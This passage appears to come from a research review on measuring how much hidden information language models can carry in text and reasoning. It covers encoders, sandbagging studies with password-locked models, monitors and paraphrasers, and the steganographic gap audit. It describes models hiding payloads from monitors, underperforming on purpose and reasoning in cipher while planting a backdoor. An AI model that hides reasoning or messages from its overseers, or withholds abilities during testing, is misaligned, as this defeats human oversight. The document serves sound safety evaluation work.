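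Karpov calls the counting task a lower bound on steganographic capacity, arguing that a model that cannot count in this way cannot reason in this way either. That argument would make counting a prerequisite for hidden reasoning rather than a lower bound. Passing the task doesn't show that a model can reason in hidden form, and a model that fails may still be able to do so with a scheme that suits it better.

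### Too few schemes and too little effort

Karpov chose the first-letter scheme after screening five candidates, with as few as five trials for each model. Two of the five hid digits in spacing or invisible characters, and every model tested did very badly at both when prompted. An ordinary program could write such text without error, so if the definition of capacity allows programs as encoders, the measured capacity of zero is wrong.

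The blog post *NEST* has a clearer example. Karpov asked GPT-4o to hide a message by arithmetic coding, a method that steers each word choice using the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next words. GPT-4o had a tool that supplied these probabilities, but it failed every time because it could not follow the procedure. A program that applied the same method to a language model hid 8 bits in 15 tokens. The demonstrated rate is therefore zero for the prompted model and about half a bit per token for the program. Which rate matters depends on the threat. The zero rate is relevant to a model that writes its reasoning without tools, but an agent that can run code could run the program.

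Short payloads also limit what a test can show. Tailor and colleagues had models encode one bit in each of several word choices. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered every four-bit payload, so it can send 4 bits per answer, but the test doesn't show at what length it would start to fail. The researchers varied the payload length for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which recovered 92% of two-bit payloads and 90% of five-bit ones. For random payloads, the exact-recovery formula converts these results to 1.5 and 4.0 bits per answer. A tester who stopped at two bits would have reported less than half the five-bit rate, and the rate was still rising at five bits.

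None of this required training. Karpov notes that prompting alone cannot bring out abilities that emerge during fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Karpov also did not look for schemes that the models might invent themselves.

### Abilities a model withholds

The simplest way for a model to withhold an ability is to refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 returned empty responses in Karpov's screening and scored zero. GPT-4.1 did better at the counting task than the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often. A table of scores that doesn't list refusals separately would make those models look incapable. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 said it would not help and then wrote sentences whose first letters matched part of the sequence. Some of those matches may be chance, since Karpov estimates that an ordinary sentence has about a 6% chance of starting with the required letter.

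Testers can see when a model refuses a task, but they may not notice when it does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To find out how well testers can recover abilities that a model hides, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers could measure a model's full ability with the password, then try to restore that ability without it and measure how much they recovered.

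Fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. Poor demonstrations restored only part of the ability, however many the model received. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning usually recovered most of the performance, although less reliably than fine-tuning.

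Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the exercise adversarial. One team prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Using prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. When training was allowed, it classified two correctly. Prompting did not reliably restore performance, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the tested task restored it fully in every sandbagging model. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not work. Fine-tuning on a correct demonstration also sometimes improved honest models, so a jump in performance does not prove that a model was holding back.

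In studies from 2026, training generally recovered more hidden performance than prompting did. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that one of these studies restored almost all of the hidden performance with a weak model as the only supervisor. The weak model first annotated examples for fine-tuning, then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The paper also describes models with a stronger lock, called circuit breaking, which makes a model's internal activity differ when the password is missing. On coding tasks, these models resisted prompting but not fine-tuning.

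Some elicitation methods do not change the model's weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that writing the first words of the model's answer recovers part of a hidden ability without training or demonstrations. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) instead alters the model's internal activity, using about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged examples as a guide. The method's robustness does not extend to circuit-broken models. In its tests on password-locked models, the paper obtains the honest examples by supplying the password, which a real tester would not have.

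### How far these results apply to steganography

Steganography is an easy case for these methods in one respect. A tester can run a program to generate as many perfect demonstrations of a known scheme as needed, and can score every attempt automatically by comparing the decoder's output with the payload. The tester can therefore use both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Experience with locked models suggests that a test that uses neither may greatly underestimate what a model can do with a given scheme.

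However, these recovery percentages can't be applied to steganography in real models. They are fractions of a known total, because the researchers built the lock and have the password. Nobody knows a real model's full steganographic ability, so a tester who doubles the measured rate by fine-tuning can't tell how much of the gap remains. The locked models may also be unusually easy to unlock. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags because of its own goals or reasoning could be harder to unlock.

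Fine-tuning a model on a program's examples teaches it that program's scheme. If the model has a different, private scheme of its own, the tester has no demonstrations of it, and training on the program's scheme may not bring it out. Evidence from locked models is mixed. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking one ability often unlocked others, but in the auditing game, training helped only when it used the task on which the model was sandbagging.

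Fine-tuning may also add an ability instead of revealing one. This matters only for claims about what the model could do before fine-tuning, not for a lower bound on what a text can carry.

Withholding also affects tests of encoding and decoding differently. If a model encodes a payload and then pretends it can't decode it, the information is still in the text, and the tester can give it to another decoder or search it with a program. If the model deliberately fails to encode the payload, the text contains nothing to find, so better decoders do not help.

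## What training an encoder adds to the measurement

Instead of prompting an encoder, a tester can train one by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for how much of the payload the decoder recovers and how innocent the text looks to a monitor. The model may find schemes that no researcher would have thought of, but the rate reached when training stops improving does not establish an upper bound on capacity.

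That inference assumes that training finds the best encoder that exists, that the reward matches the constraints in the definition of capacity, and that no later run with more computation or a larger model can do better. If any of these assumptions fails, the trained rate is at best a lower bound, though often a higher one than prompting gives.

### Trained small models and prompted large ones

In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025) trained the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to hide messages while summarising a text. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the summaries and acted as the monitor. The reward was undetected accuracy, the share of messages that the decoder recovered and the monitor missed. The researchers also prompted larger private models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

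*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* reports best results of 60% accuracy with 4-bit payloads for trained open models and 65% accuracy with 24-bit payloads for prompted private models. If all payloads were equally likely, these results correspond to about 1.5 and 14.7 bits under the exact-recovery formula. The best prompted model therefore sent roughly ten times as much information as the best trained one, so the trained rate was not a general upper bound.

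The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and each figure is the best of several. In one prompted set-up, where the models could first exchange messages to coordinate, o1-preview reached 66% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57%, according to the Apart Research page on the project. The same page reports a gain from training of about 20% for 3-bit payloads and less for other sizes. Karpov and colleagues call the models' abilities rudimentary but found that explicit algorithmic guidance improved them markedly, which suggests that the results were limited more by the lack of a good scheme than by the room in the texts.

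In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns a given scheme by imitating correct examples, so it doesn't have to discover one. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues used this method to teach models to carry 32-bit secrets with 87% accuracy. Those secrets are eight times the size of the payload in the best reinforcement-learning result above.

How well training an encoder works depends heavily on the scheme. *StegoBench* (2026) tests which of 18 published schemes a model can learn from examples. With two schemes based on word choice, at most about 3% of the hidden bits were wrong. Schemes that required control over a text's structure or overall statistics were much less reliable, and several collapsed during training. Small and mid-sized models often did as well as larger ones on the schemes that worked. The schemes that failed already existed as algorithms, so their failure is evidence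 about this kind of training but only weak evidence of how much a text can hold.

### Codes that training fails to find

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. *Some negative steganography results* describes an experiment in which this limit kept a model from learning a 1-bit code. The prompt labelled a film review "red" or "blue", and GPT-2-large, a small early model, had to continue the review. A classifier trained alongside it guessed the colour from the review alone, and the model was rewarded for the classifier's accuracy. After 200 training steps, the classifier still did no better than chance.

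The set-up had no monitor, so the model could have named the colour. Training penalised it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, but reducing the penalty didn't help. When the initial fine-tuning data sometimes contained words related to the right colour, the model learned to use such words more often and the classifier learned to infer the colour from them. Capacity was thus at least 1 bit, although the run without those words in the initial data had demonstrated zero.

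A second experiment used a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning, repeatedly selecting good answers and fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on them. The hidden bit was whether the user was over 40. Performance levelled off after six rounds without rising significantly above chance, although it passed 70% when the researchers allowed obvious hints. In the post, the researchers describe these as quick experiments and expect better training to succeed. A commenter objected that the experiments lacked a positive control, a case in which the same training does produce steganography. Without one, a tester can't tell whether the code is hard to learn or the training is badly set up.

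Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) provide such a control in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, to hide five bits in the formatting of its answers to mathematics questions. In one condition, which tests message passing, the prompt supplied the bits to hide. In the other, which tests hidden reasoning, the prompt supplied five zeros and ones, and the model had to work out and hide whether their running total was odd or even after each number.

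Message passing became nearly perfect within about a hundred steps. Hidden reasoning had reached only 69% accuracy by the last evaluation, at step 760, compared with 50% for guessing. The final model in that run got the first bit right but was close to guessing from the third onwards. Both conditions used the same kind of answer, the same formatting scheme and the same monitor, so the success of message passing shows that the texts could carry all five bits. Hidden reasoning plateaued because calculating and hiding at the same time is difficult, so its accuracy does not measure the capacity of the text.

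The result after reinforcement learning may not be the limit of what this model can learn. A model can fail under reinforcement learning because it is incapable or because it never happens to try the right behaviour, so Schulz and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct examples. On a slightly harder sum, the same Qwen model learned hidden reasoning to 95% accuracy after 10,200 steps, compared with 500 for message passing. On a second task, tracking a ball under five cups, the researchers stopped its hidden-reasoning run at 1,400 steps, twice what message passing had needed, with accuracy at 40%. Stopping the sum run at twice its message-passing budget would have missed the success there, so the cups run may also have ended too early. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, by contrast, learned the cups task in 1,900 steps but after 10,000 steps on the sum was still at 39%, where guessing gives 33%.

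Whether training works can also depend on the reward and the size of the model. In another experiment, the cover was a packing problem. The model listed several trial packings, and the hidden bits determined whether certain items were included. With a reward for each correct bit, the 35-billion-parameter model went from chance to 100% in about twenty steps. With a reward for only the final answer, it stayed at chance, while a 397-billion-parameter model reached 100% by step 30.

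Schulz and colleagues nevertheless describe their experiments as estimating an upper bound on how much steganographic reasoning models can learn. They argue that the set-up makes learning easy, because they explicitly teach the behaviour, the calculations are simple and the feedback is dense. This is a reasonable basis for judging current models in deployment. But they also give two reasons why the estimate might be too low. Their schemes may be unusually hard to learn, and they applied their strongest training methods to models below the frontier, a concern that the outcome-only result makes hard to dismiss.

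Trained decoders have the same limitation. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) trains four classifiers and uses the best score to estimate how much of a hidden message is recoverable, but a fifth classifier might score higher.

### What the reward measures

Even a perfect optimiser finds only the best encoder for the reward it receives. In Schulz and colleagues' main experiments, the reward was the share of correctly decoded bits, reduced in proportion to how suspicious the answer looked to the monitor, GPT-5-mini, plus a small bonus for a well-formed ending. It did not depend on whether the answer to the mathematics question was correct. The monitor didn't know the encoding scheme, and Schulz and colleagues note that a monitor given a description of it could decode the formatting directly.

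The measured rate also depends on the monitor's instructions. With the instructions used in training, the monitor passed 91% of mathematics answers that carried bits in their formatting. With instructions that mentioned hidden information, it passed 64% of more general answers that used the same scheme. A rate that depends on the lenient monitor may exceed the capacity under the stricter one, and then it isn't a lower bound on that capacity. Training can also stop at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the reward. In one early run, the encoder settled on opening its answers with a conspicuous row of bold and plain words, although less suspicious ways to encode the bits were available.

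Keeping the monitor fixed during training is a further simplification, because a real developer could respond to the encoder by improving the defence. Anwar and colleagues train the defence, using reinforcement learning to teach a paraphraser to remove hidden information while keeping the visible reasoning useful.

*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*, an ICML 2026 paper, shows how much one trained encoder's rate can vary with these constraints. The researchers added a few trainable layers to a frozen language model and trained them towards a minimum-entropy coupling, which matches random payload bits to the model's usual word probabilities as efficiently as possible. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* proves that no perfectly undetectable scheme is more efficient than one that uses such a coupling.

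The trained encoder embeds random 128-bit payloads at about 1.8 bits per token, so a payload fits in roughly 71 tokens. A classifier that uses only features of the text separates these texts from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.62. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random text with a payload as more suspicious than a random text without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second classifier, which uses the model's logits (the scores from which it computes word probabilities), achieves an AUC of 1.00, so this encoder's undetected rate is practically zero against a monitor with access to the logits.

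The researchers then had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase the texts, using 13 prompts that ranged from minimal edits to structural rewrites. The share of wrong bits rose from 12.8% to 48.7%. The abstract's wording leaves some doubt about whether the lower figure is the error rate without paraphrasing or the rate under the mildest prompt. Suppose it is the former. If errors hit each bit independently with probability e, every sent bit carries 1 − h(e) bits of information, where h is the binary entropy:

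1 − h(0.128) ≈ 0.45

1 − h(0.487) ≈ 0.0005

A 128-bit payload then delivers about 57 bits before paraphrasing and 0.06 after. The rate of 1.8 bits per token counts all the bits sent, but only about 0.8 bits per token would be usable before paraphrasing.

For a given average error rate, the text carries the least information when the errors are independent. If three of the 128 bits always survived paraphrasing and the other 125 were coin flips, the average error rate would be 48.8%, close to the measured rate, but the text would carry 3 bits instead of 0.06. So the paper's statement that paraphrasing destroys the channel is fair for this code if the errors are roughly independent.

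The trained encoder's result doesn't cover every code that could survive paraphrasing. The training objective rewards efficiency and undetectability, and both favour hiding the message in fine details of word choice, which a paraphraser changes first. An encoder trained with the paraphraser included could give up most of the 1.8 bits per token and repeat a short message in features of the text that paraphrasing is less likely to change. One of Roger and Greenblatt's hand-built schemes got about 2 bits per answer through a paraphraser, although that paraphraser was an older and probably weaker model.

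### Why a flat training curve is weak evidence

An encoder may not have reached its limit even if its training curve rises and then stays level for hundreds of steps. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) show in *RL Grokking Recipe* how misleading such a plateau can be. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming puzzles in an invented language. Before training, the model solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each.

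Training made no progress when it rewarded only complete solutions. The method compares several attempts at the same puzzle and strengthens the better ones, so it has nothing to strengthen when every attempt fails. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with complete solutions still below 0.01%. Starting from that model, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

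The puzzles don't involve steganography, but the mechanism applies to any reward that is zero for almost every attempt. Sun and colleagues' runs made 768 attempts per step. If the model found a workable code once in a million attempts, the average wait for the first success would be about 1,300 steps, and the curve would be flat until then. A run of 500 steps would have a 68% chance of no success, in which case its curve would look the same as that of a run in which no better code existed.

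A change in the training set-up often ends a plateau. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) reviews evidence that rewards given only at the end of a task become useful when the data or prompts keep the task near the limit of the model's current ability. For steganography, a tester could start with one-bit payloads and lengthen them, reward individual bits before whole messages, or begin with a model already trained on examples of some scheme. If several such runs with different starting points level off at the same rate, it is more plausible that this rate is close to the most the model can learn. All the runs could still miss a better code, especially if they share a model, a reward or a decoder.

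### When the trained rate meets a proved ceiling

Training does settle capacity when the trained rate equals an independently proved upper bound under the same constraints. Aharoni, Sabag and Permuter (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Solution for the Feedback Capacity*, achieved this for the Ising channel, a simple noisy channel with no steganography. Each received symbol is equally likely to be the one just sent or the one before it. The encoder sees what the receiver got and can use it to choose the next symbol.

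The researchers trained a neural network to choose symbols so as to maximise the rate, and they explicitly treat the result as a lower bound. The trained encoder also helped them find an upper bound. With an alphabet of three symbols, it kept returning to the same six situations. The researchers represented these situations and the transitions between them as a graph, then applied a theorem that gives a valid upper bound on capacity for any such graph. A poorly trained encoder might have led to an upper bound too high to be useful, but the bound would still have been valid.

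For alphabets of up to eight symbols, the upper bound equals a rate that the researchers proved achievable. With three symbols, capacity is 0.96 bits per transmitted symbol, and further training cannot raise it.

Above eight symbols, the simple code that was optimal for small alphabets falls behind the trained rate, which keeps improving. Of the two training methods the researchers tried, one gave higher rates up to 15 symbols but did not converge for larger alphabets, where the other gave higher rates. For 100 symbols, a coding scheme shows that capacity is at least 4.2 bits, and a general upper bound shows that it is at most 5.0 bits. Training can narrow that range only by raising the lower bound, because lowering the upper bound requires a better proof.

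Aharoni and colleagues knew the exact probabilities of their channel. Nobody knows these for a paraphraser, but the same reasoning works for text whenever we can find an upper bound another way. In the example of ten places with four wordings each, the upper bound was 20 bits. If a trained encoder reliably sends 20 bits, it has reached capacity. If it reliably sends only 18, capacity is between 18 and 20 bits, and better training can add at most 2.

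An encoder's measured rate should be compared with a limit that assumes the same constraints. The ICML encoder's training objective is the most efficient perfectly undetectable scheme, but a classifier can separate its texts from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.62, so it is not perfectly undetectable. Even if its rate matched the limit for perfectly undetectable schemes, another equally detectable encoder might send more.

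## Measures that compare two readers and bound capacity on neither side

In the tests described so far, the tester chose the payload and could count how much of it arrived. This isn't possible with a model's ordinary chain of thought, because nobody knows whether it holds a payload. There is also no collection of reasoning known to be free of hidden content to compare it with, since normal reasoning differs widely between models. Anwar and colleagues therefore study what readers can do with a text. Their steganographic gap compares how much the text helps a reader who can decode any hidden content with how much it helps one who cannot.

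A large gap between the two readers can show that a model hides reasoning it relies on. But the gap measures usefulness rather than bits, and estimates of it can be too high or too low, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on capacity.

### Scores with and without the text

The reader who may know the code is the receiver. When a model reads back its own chain of thought, it is both encoder and receiver. The other reader is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. An auditor picks a task with known answers and a scoring rule, such as the percentage of correct answers. The definition then needs four scores:

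- R₁, the receiver's best achievable score with the text;
- R₀, the receiver's best achievable score without it;
- S₁, the trusted reader's best achievable score with the text;
- S₀, the trusted reader's best achievable score without it.

"Best achievable" means the highest average score that any strategy open to that reader could reach. The text's benefit to the receiver is R₁ − R₀, its benefit to the trusted reader is S₁ − S₀, and the gap is

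G = (R₁ − R₀) − (S₁ − S₀).

The gap has the same units as the score, so with accuracy it comes out in percentage points. Dividing it by the receiver's benefit gives the normalised gap, which has no units:

G / (R₁ − R₀) = 1 − (S₁ − S₀) / (R₁ − R₀).

This measure is 1 if only the receiver gains and 0 if both readers gain equally. It has no fixed minimum, and it is undefined if the receiver gains nothing.

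The benefit is a form of usable information, a concept from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020). Usable information depends on what a given class of readers can do, and it can differ greatly from mutual information. In one experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct got 32% of a set of school mathematics problems right when it had to answer immediately, and 91% when it could first read reasoning it had written earlier. The benefit is 59 points, even though the reasoning adds zero bits of Shannon information about the answer for anyone who has the question, because the question already determines the answer. The benefit arises because the readers had to answer without reasoning. A reader free to reason could write a similar text and score about 91% without help.

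Processing a text can also increase its usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for the benefit or the gap. A small gap on the original text therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap after someone rewrites it.

### Why an estimate can err in either direction

No tester can try every strategy, so each of the four best scores has to be estimated from the best result that the tester actually obtains. Apart from sampling error, that result is never above the true value. For a single score this gives a lower bound, as it does for a demonstrated rate. But the gap adds two of the scores and subtracts the other two. If the estimates of R₁, R₀, S₁ and S₀ fall short by r₁, r₀, s₁ and s₀, none of them negative, it follows that

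measured gap = G − r₁ + r₀ + s₁ − s₀.

Underestimating R₀ or S₁ makes the measured gap too large, and underestimating R₁ or S₀ makes it too small. Unless the tester knows something about the sizes of these underestimates, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

Suppose the receiver's true best scores on a multiple-choice test are 90% with the text and 40% without it, and the trusted reader's are 70% and 40%. The table shows what happens if the tester underestimates some of these scores by 10 points.

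| Underestimated score | Receiver's benefit | Trusted reader's benefit | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Receiver with the text | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Receiver without the text | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Trusted reader with the text | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Trusted reader without the text | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Both readers with the text | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |

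In the last row the errors cancel in the gap, but the normalised gap is still wrong.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that underestimating the trusted reader's benefit produces false alarms and that underestimating the receiver's benefit hides real steganography. But each benefit is the difference between performance with the text and performance without it, so a weak attempt at the task without the text inflates the benefit.

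A guaranteed minimum for the gap would require upper bounds on R₀ and S₁, and a guaranteed maximum would require upper bounds on R₁ and S₀. For some tasks, the scores without the text, R₀ and S₀, are known. For example, both are exactly 50% if the answer is a fair coin flip unrelated to the question. The shortfalls r₁ and s₁ still affect the measured gap, with opposite signs.

Some scores in the experiments are clearly below the best achievable. When the researchers disguised every word of the mathematics reasoning, the trusted reader got 27.6% right with the text and 32.2% without it, so it would have done better to ignore the text. The researchers correct for this by recording the higher of the two scores, which sets the benefit to zero, but this correction can't show whether there was a better way to use the text.

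A larger shortfall appears in an experiment with loan applications. The researchers trained a model to summarise applications in a positive or negative tone depending on whether the applicant was Welsh or English. Nationality also determined the correct loan decision. With the summary, both readers predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time, but they named the nationality correctly only 44% and 46% of the time. A reader could have named the nationality with about 88% accuracy by inferring it from the predicted decision. Both scores were some 40 points below that, even though the researchers had tried hard to find good prompts.

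### What changes the measured gap

In one set of experiments, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a small Qwen model to work out whether a coin ended up heads or tails after a series of flips. The first reasoned in plain words, the second used one codeword for each side of the coin, and the third used two codewords for each side, including the second version's. When the first version read the third version's reasoning, the normalised gap was 0.92.

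Two other pairings show that the gap depends on more than the number of codewords the trusted reader is missing. When the two-codeword version read the four-codeword version's reasoning, it lacked two codewords and the gap was 0.29. When the plain version read the two-codeword version's reasoning, it also lacked two codewords, but the gap was 0.70. Perhaps a reader who knows half of a code can infer much of the rest from context. The answer is a single bit in all of these cases.

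Six other codes allow an even closer comparison. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries and to read it back. Nationality again determined the decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. The receiver made the right decision every time with all six codes, so each carried the same hidden bit without error, but the receiver's lead over the trusted reader ranged from 27 to 52 points across the codes.

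Part of that spread came from a poor estimate. The trusted reader scored only 47.8% on the code that produced the 52-point gap, apparently because the summaries looked unlike those in its training. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its score rose to 65.2%, which cuts the gap to about 35 points. Extra computation also narrowed the gap in the coin experiment, because the longer the trusted reader could reason about the two-codeword text, the more often it worked out the code.

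A trusted reader can also be too weak without the text, which raises its benefit from the text and lowers the gap. On the mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 15% without the reasoning and 93% with it when the text was fully legible. It gained 78 points and the larger receiver gained 59, so the gap was −19 points. When the researchers disguised a quarter of the words in the trusted reader's copy, the gap was still −2.5 points, so an auditor with only the smaller model would have seen no sign of hidden information. With the same share of words disguised, a trusted reader as strong as the receiver gave a gap of +5.2 points.

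A trusted reader's refusals can push the normalised gap to its maximum. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher while it planted a backdoor in a program, and the readers had to find the secret input that triggered the backdoor. With GPT-5 as the trusted reader, the normalised gap was 0.50 after 4,000 training examples and 1.00 after 6,000, because GPT-5 then found none of the secret inputs. But GPT-5 often returned an empty reply to enciphered text, possibly because of its safety training. With an ordinary GPT-4.1 as the trusted reader, the normalised gap was only 0.20.

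The receiver also did much worse after 6,000 examples, and its benefit fell from 88 points to 24. The gap with GPT-5 fell from 44 points to 24, but the normalised gap doubled. Someone who saw only the normalised figure would conclude that the model had become much better at hidden reasoning.

### How the choice of task changes the result

The gap also depends on what the auditor asks the readers to do. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in the trusted reader's copy of the reasoning but left the numbers legible. On multiple-choice questions, mostly in mathematics and science, disguising every word produced a gap of only 2.5 points, because the numbers were usually enough to find the answer. They also inserted remarks about being under evaluation into half of the texts and asked the readers which texts contained one. On that task, the same disguise produced a gap of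 37 points and a normalised gap of 1.

Even if a tester calculated the gap exactly, a gap of zero would not mean that the text held no payload. Anwar and colleagues prove this by construction. Let A be the bit the readers must predict, and let W be a fair coin flip that the receiver will learn only after the audit. The encoder sends one bit that records whether A and W are equal, encrypted with a key that only the receiver shares. The receiver can decrypt this bit during the audit, but without W the bit doesn't help predict A, so the gap is zero. Once the receiver learns W, it knows A with certainty. In practice, W could be any fact about a model's working environment that the auditors didn't reproduce.

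They also prove that for any finite list of tasks, some payload produces a gap of zero on every task in the list and a positive gap on a task outside it. The payload only has to be unrelated to the answers the auditor checks and to the prompt that produced the text. The proof doesn't limit the payload's length, so a gap of zero on every audited task is not an upper bound on capacity.

A positive gap can likewise appear when the text contains no code. Suppose the text is only a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no answer. A receiver that interprets it as well as possible is right 69% of the time, while a trusted reader that can only give the same reply every time is right 50% of the time. The 19-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the readers' ability.

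If the task is to tell texts with a payload from ordinary ones, the receiver always knows which is which, and the trusted reader has unlimited computing power, then the normalised gap is exactly 1 − TV. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical probability distributions and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Perfectly undetectable steganography makes TV 0, so the normalised gap is 1 whether the payload is one bit or a thousand.

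### Anthropic's paraphrase-and-train test

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (Roger, 2025) describes an Anthropic test for encoded reasoning that compares two training runs. Roger took 10,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another model paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, on the original solutions and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording carried hidden steps that the model needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse on new problems. It did about as well, which Roger took as evidence against encoded reasoning.

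According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic also used this test in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026), which reports the model's safety evaluations. They add that, as of April 2026, no other frontier developer had publicly reported a test to rule out encoded reasoning.

Like the steganographic gap, the test's result is the difference between two estimates, one of the best score a base model could reach after learning from the original solutions and one of the best it could reach after learning from the paraphrases. Each training run may fall short of the best achievable score, so the difference can again be too large or too small.

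If the two copies do equally well, the original solutions may have contained no code, a code may have survived paraphrasing, or the base model may have failed to learn one from the examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code, damaged ordinary reasoning, or made the solutions harder to learn from. Roger notes that paraphrasing and retraining make both outcomes harder to interpret.

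Anwar and colleagues tested the paraphrasing step on the six codes for loan summaries and found that it did not reliably remove them. Paraphrasing also damaged ordinary content. According to a model that compared each reworded summary with the original, light paraphrasing preserved the meaning in about 97% of cases and more aggressive paraphrasing in 84%. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. On summaries without any code, the aggressive paraphraser raised a reader's accuracy from 71% to 74% on applications that deserved approval but lowered it from 67% to 59% on those that deserved rejection. In a paraphrase-and-train test, such a drop could be mistaken for the removal of encoded reasoning.

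A fall in the decoder's score doesn't show that the code is gone. For one code, the receiver's accuracy after aggressive paraphrasing was 38%, worse than guessing on a two-way decision. Reversing every answer would have raised the accuracy to 62% and the measured gap from −32 points to about −8.

Roger's result suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mathematical ability did not depend heavily on a code in the details of its wording that the base model could learn. If it had, the copy trained on paraphrases would probably have done noticeably worse. But the result does not limit how many bits the wording could hold, because a payload unrelated to the mathematics would not affect either copy's score.

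Testers can avoid the retraining step by paraphrasing the reasoning while the model is still working. In an exploratory test of this kind, described in a discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, performance fell. However, cutting the reasoning into blocks without paraphrasing had already reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by about 7%. One suggestion was to train the model with the paraphraser in place so that it would be used to the interruptions, but the model might then learn a version of the code that works in paraphrased text.

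*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats a similar drop as a sign of encoded reasoning. It measures how much a meaning-preserving paraphrase disrupts a model's reasoning and compares that with the disruption in a healthy baseline. The comparison helps separate the loss of a code from ordinary paraphrasing damage, provided that paraphrasing otherwise harms both kinds of text equally.

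### When a task score tells more than a count of bits

The steganographic gap depends on the chosen task, which can help an auditor who wants to find harmful hidden reasoning. One hidden bit that indicates to a model whether it is under evaluation could change what it does, while a developer's watermark might hold many more bits that only identify where the text came from. The gap can be large for the evaluation bit and zero for the watermark, although a count of bits would rank the watermark higher. Measuring the gap also requires no sample of innocent text, and it can expose a code that is statistically undetectable.

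The auditor may choose the wrong task, so Anwar and colleagues propose using a set of tasks, each matched to a specific threat. They prove that adding tasks can never increase the range of payloads that escape detection. They also suggest comparing several trusted readers, because a gap that persists with more capable readers is better evidence of a code. An auditor who finds a gap can train a paraphraser to shrink it. When they did this in the coin experiment, the trusted reader's benefit rose from about 4 to 48 points while the receiver's stayed at 51, so the paraphraser had translated the code into language that both could use.

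A receiver might deliberately do badly during the audit to hide its advantage. The researchers reply that ignoring the text would look suspicious, so the receiver would have to match the trusted reader's performance. That is difficult if it doesn't know which trusted reader the auditor is using. The audit would still miss hidden information that the receiver uses only afterward, because the readers' answers would not yet reflect it.

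These replies are good reasons to investigate a large gap, especially one that persists with strong trusted readers. They are weaker reasons to clear a model with a gap of zero, because no set of tasks covers every later use of a text.

The same experiments can sometimes also yield a demonstrated rate. For instance, if the two nationalities were equally common in the loan summaries and only the code revealed them, a receiver that always identified the right one would have obtained 1 bit per summary. This calculation does not use the trusted reader's score.

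## Ceilings from the entropy of the text

In the example of ten places with four wordings each, counting the possible answers gave an upper bound of 20 bits. For real text the count is enormous, and most of the possible answers are gibberish that no monitor would accept. Entropy gives a much lower figure because it depends on how likely each answer is.

### The basic bound

Let M be the payload, Q the public context and X the answer, and suppose that the payload is independent of the public context. The information that the answer carries about the payload is

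I(M; X | Q) = H(X | Q) − H(X | Q, M).

H(X | Q), the entropy of the text given the public context, is the uncertainty about the text for someone who knows only that context. H(X | Q, M) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the payload, and it comes from choices the encoder makes at random. The payload information in the text is the first quantity minus the second. Since H(X | Q, M) can't be negative, the payload information can't exceed H(X | Q). An encoder reaches this limit if the payload determines every choice that the public context leaves open.

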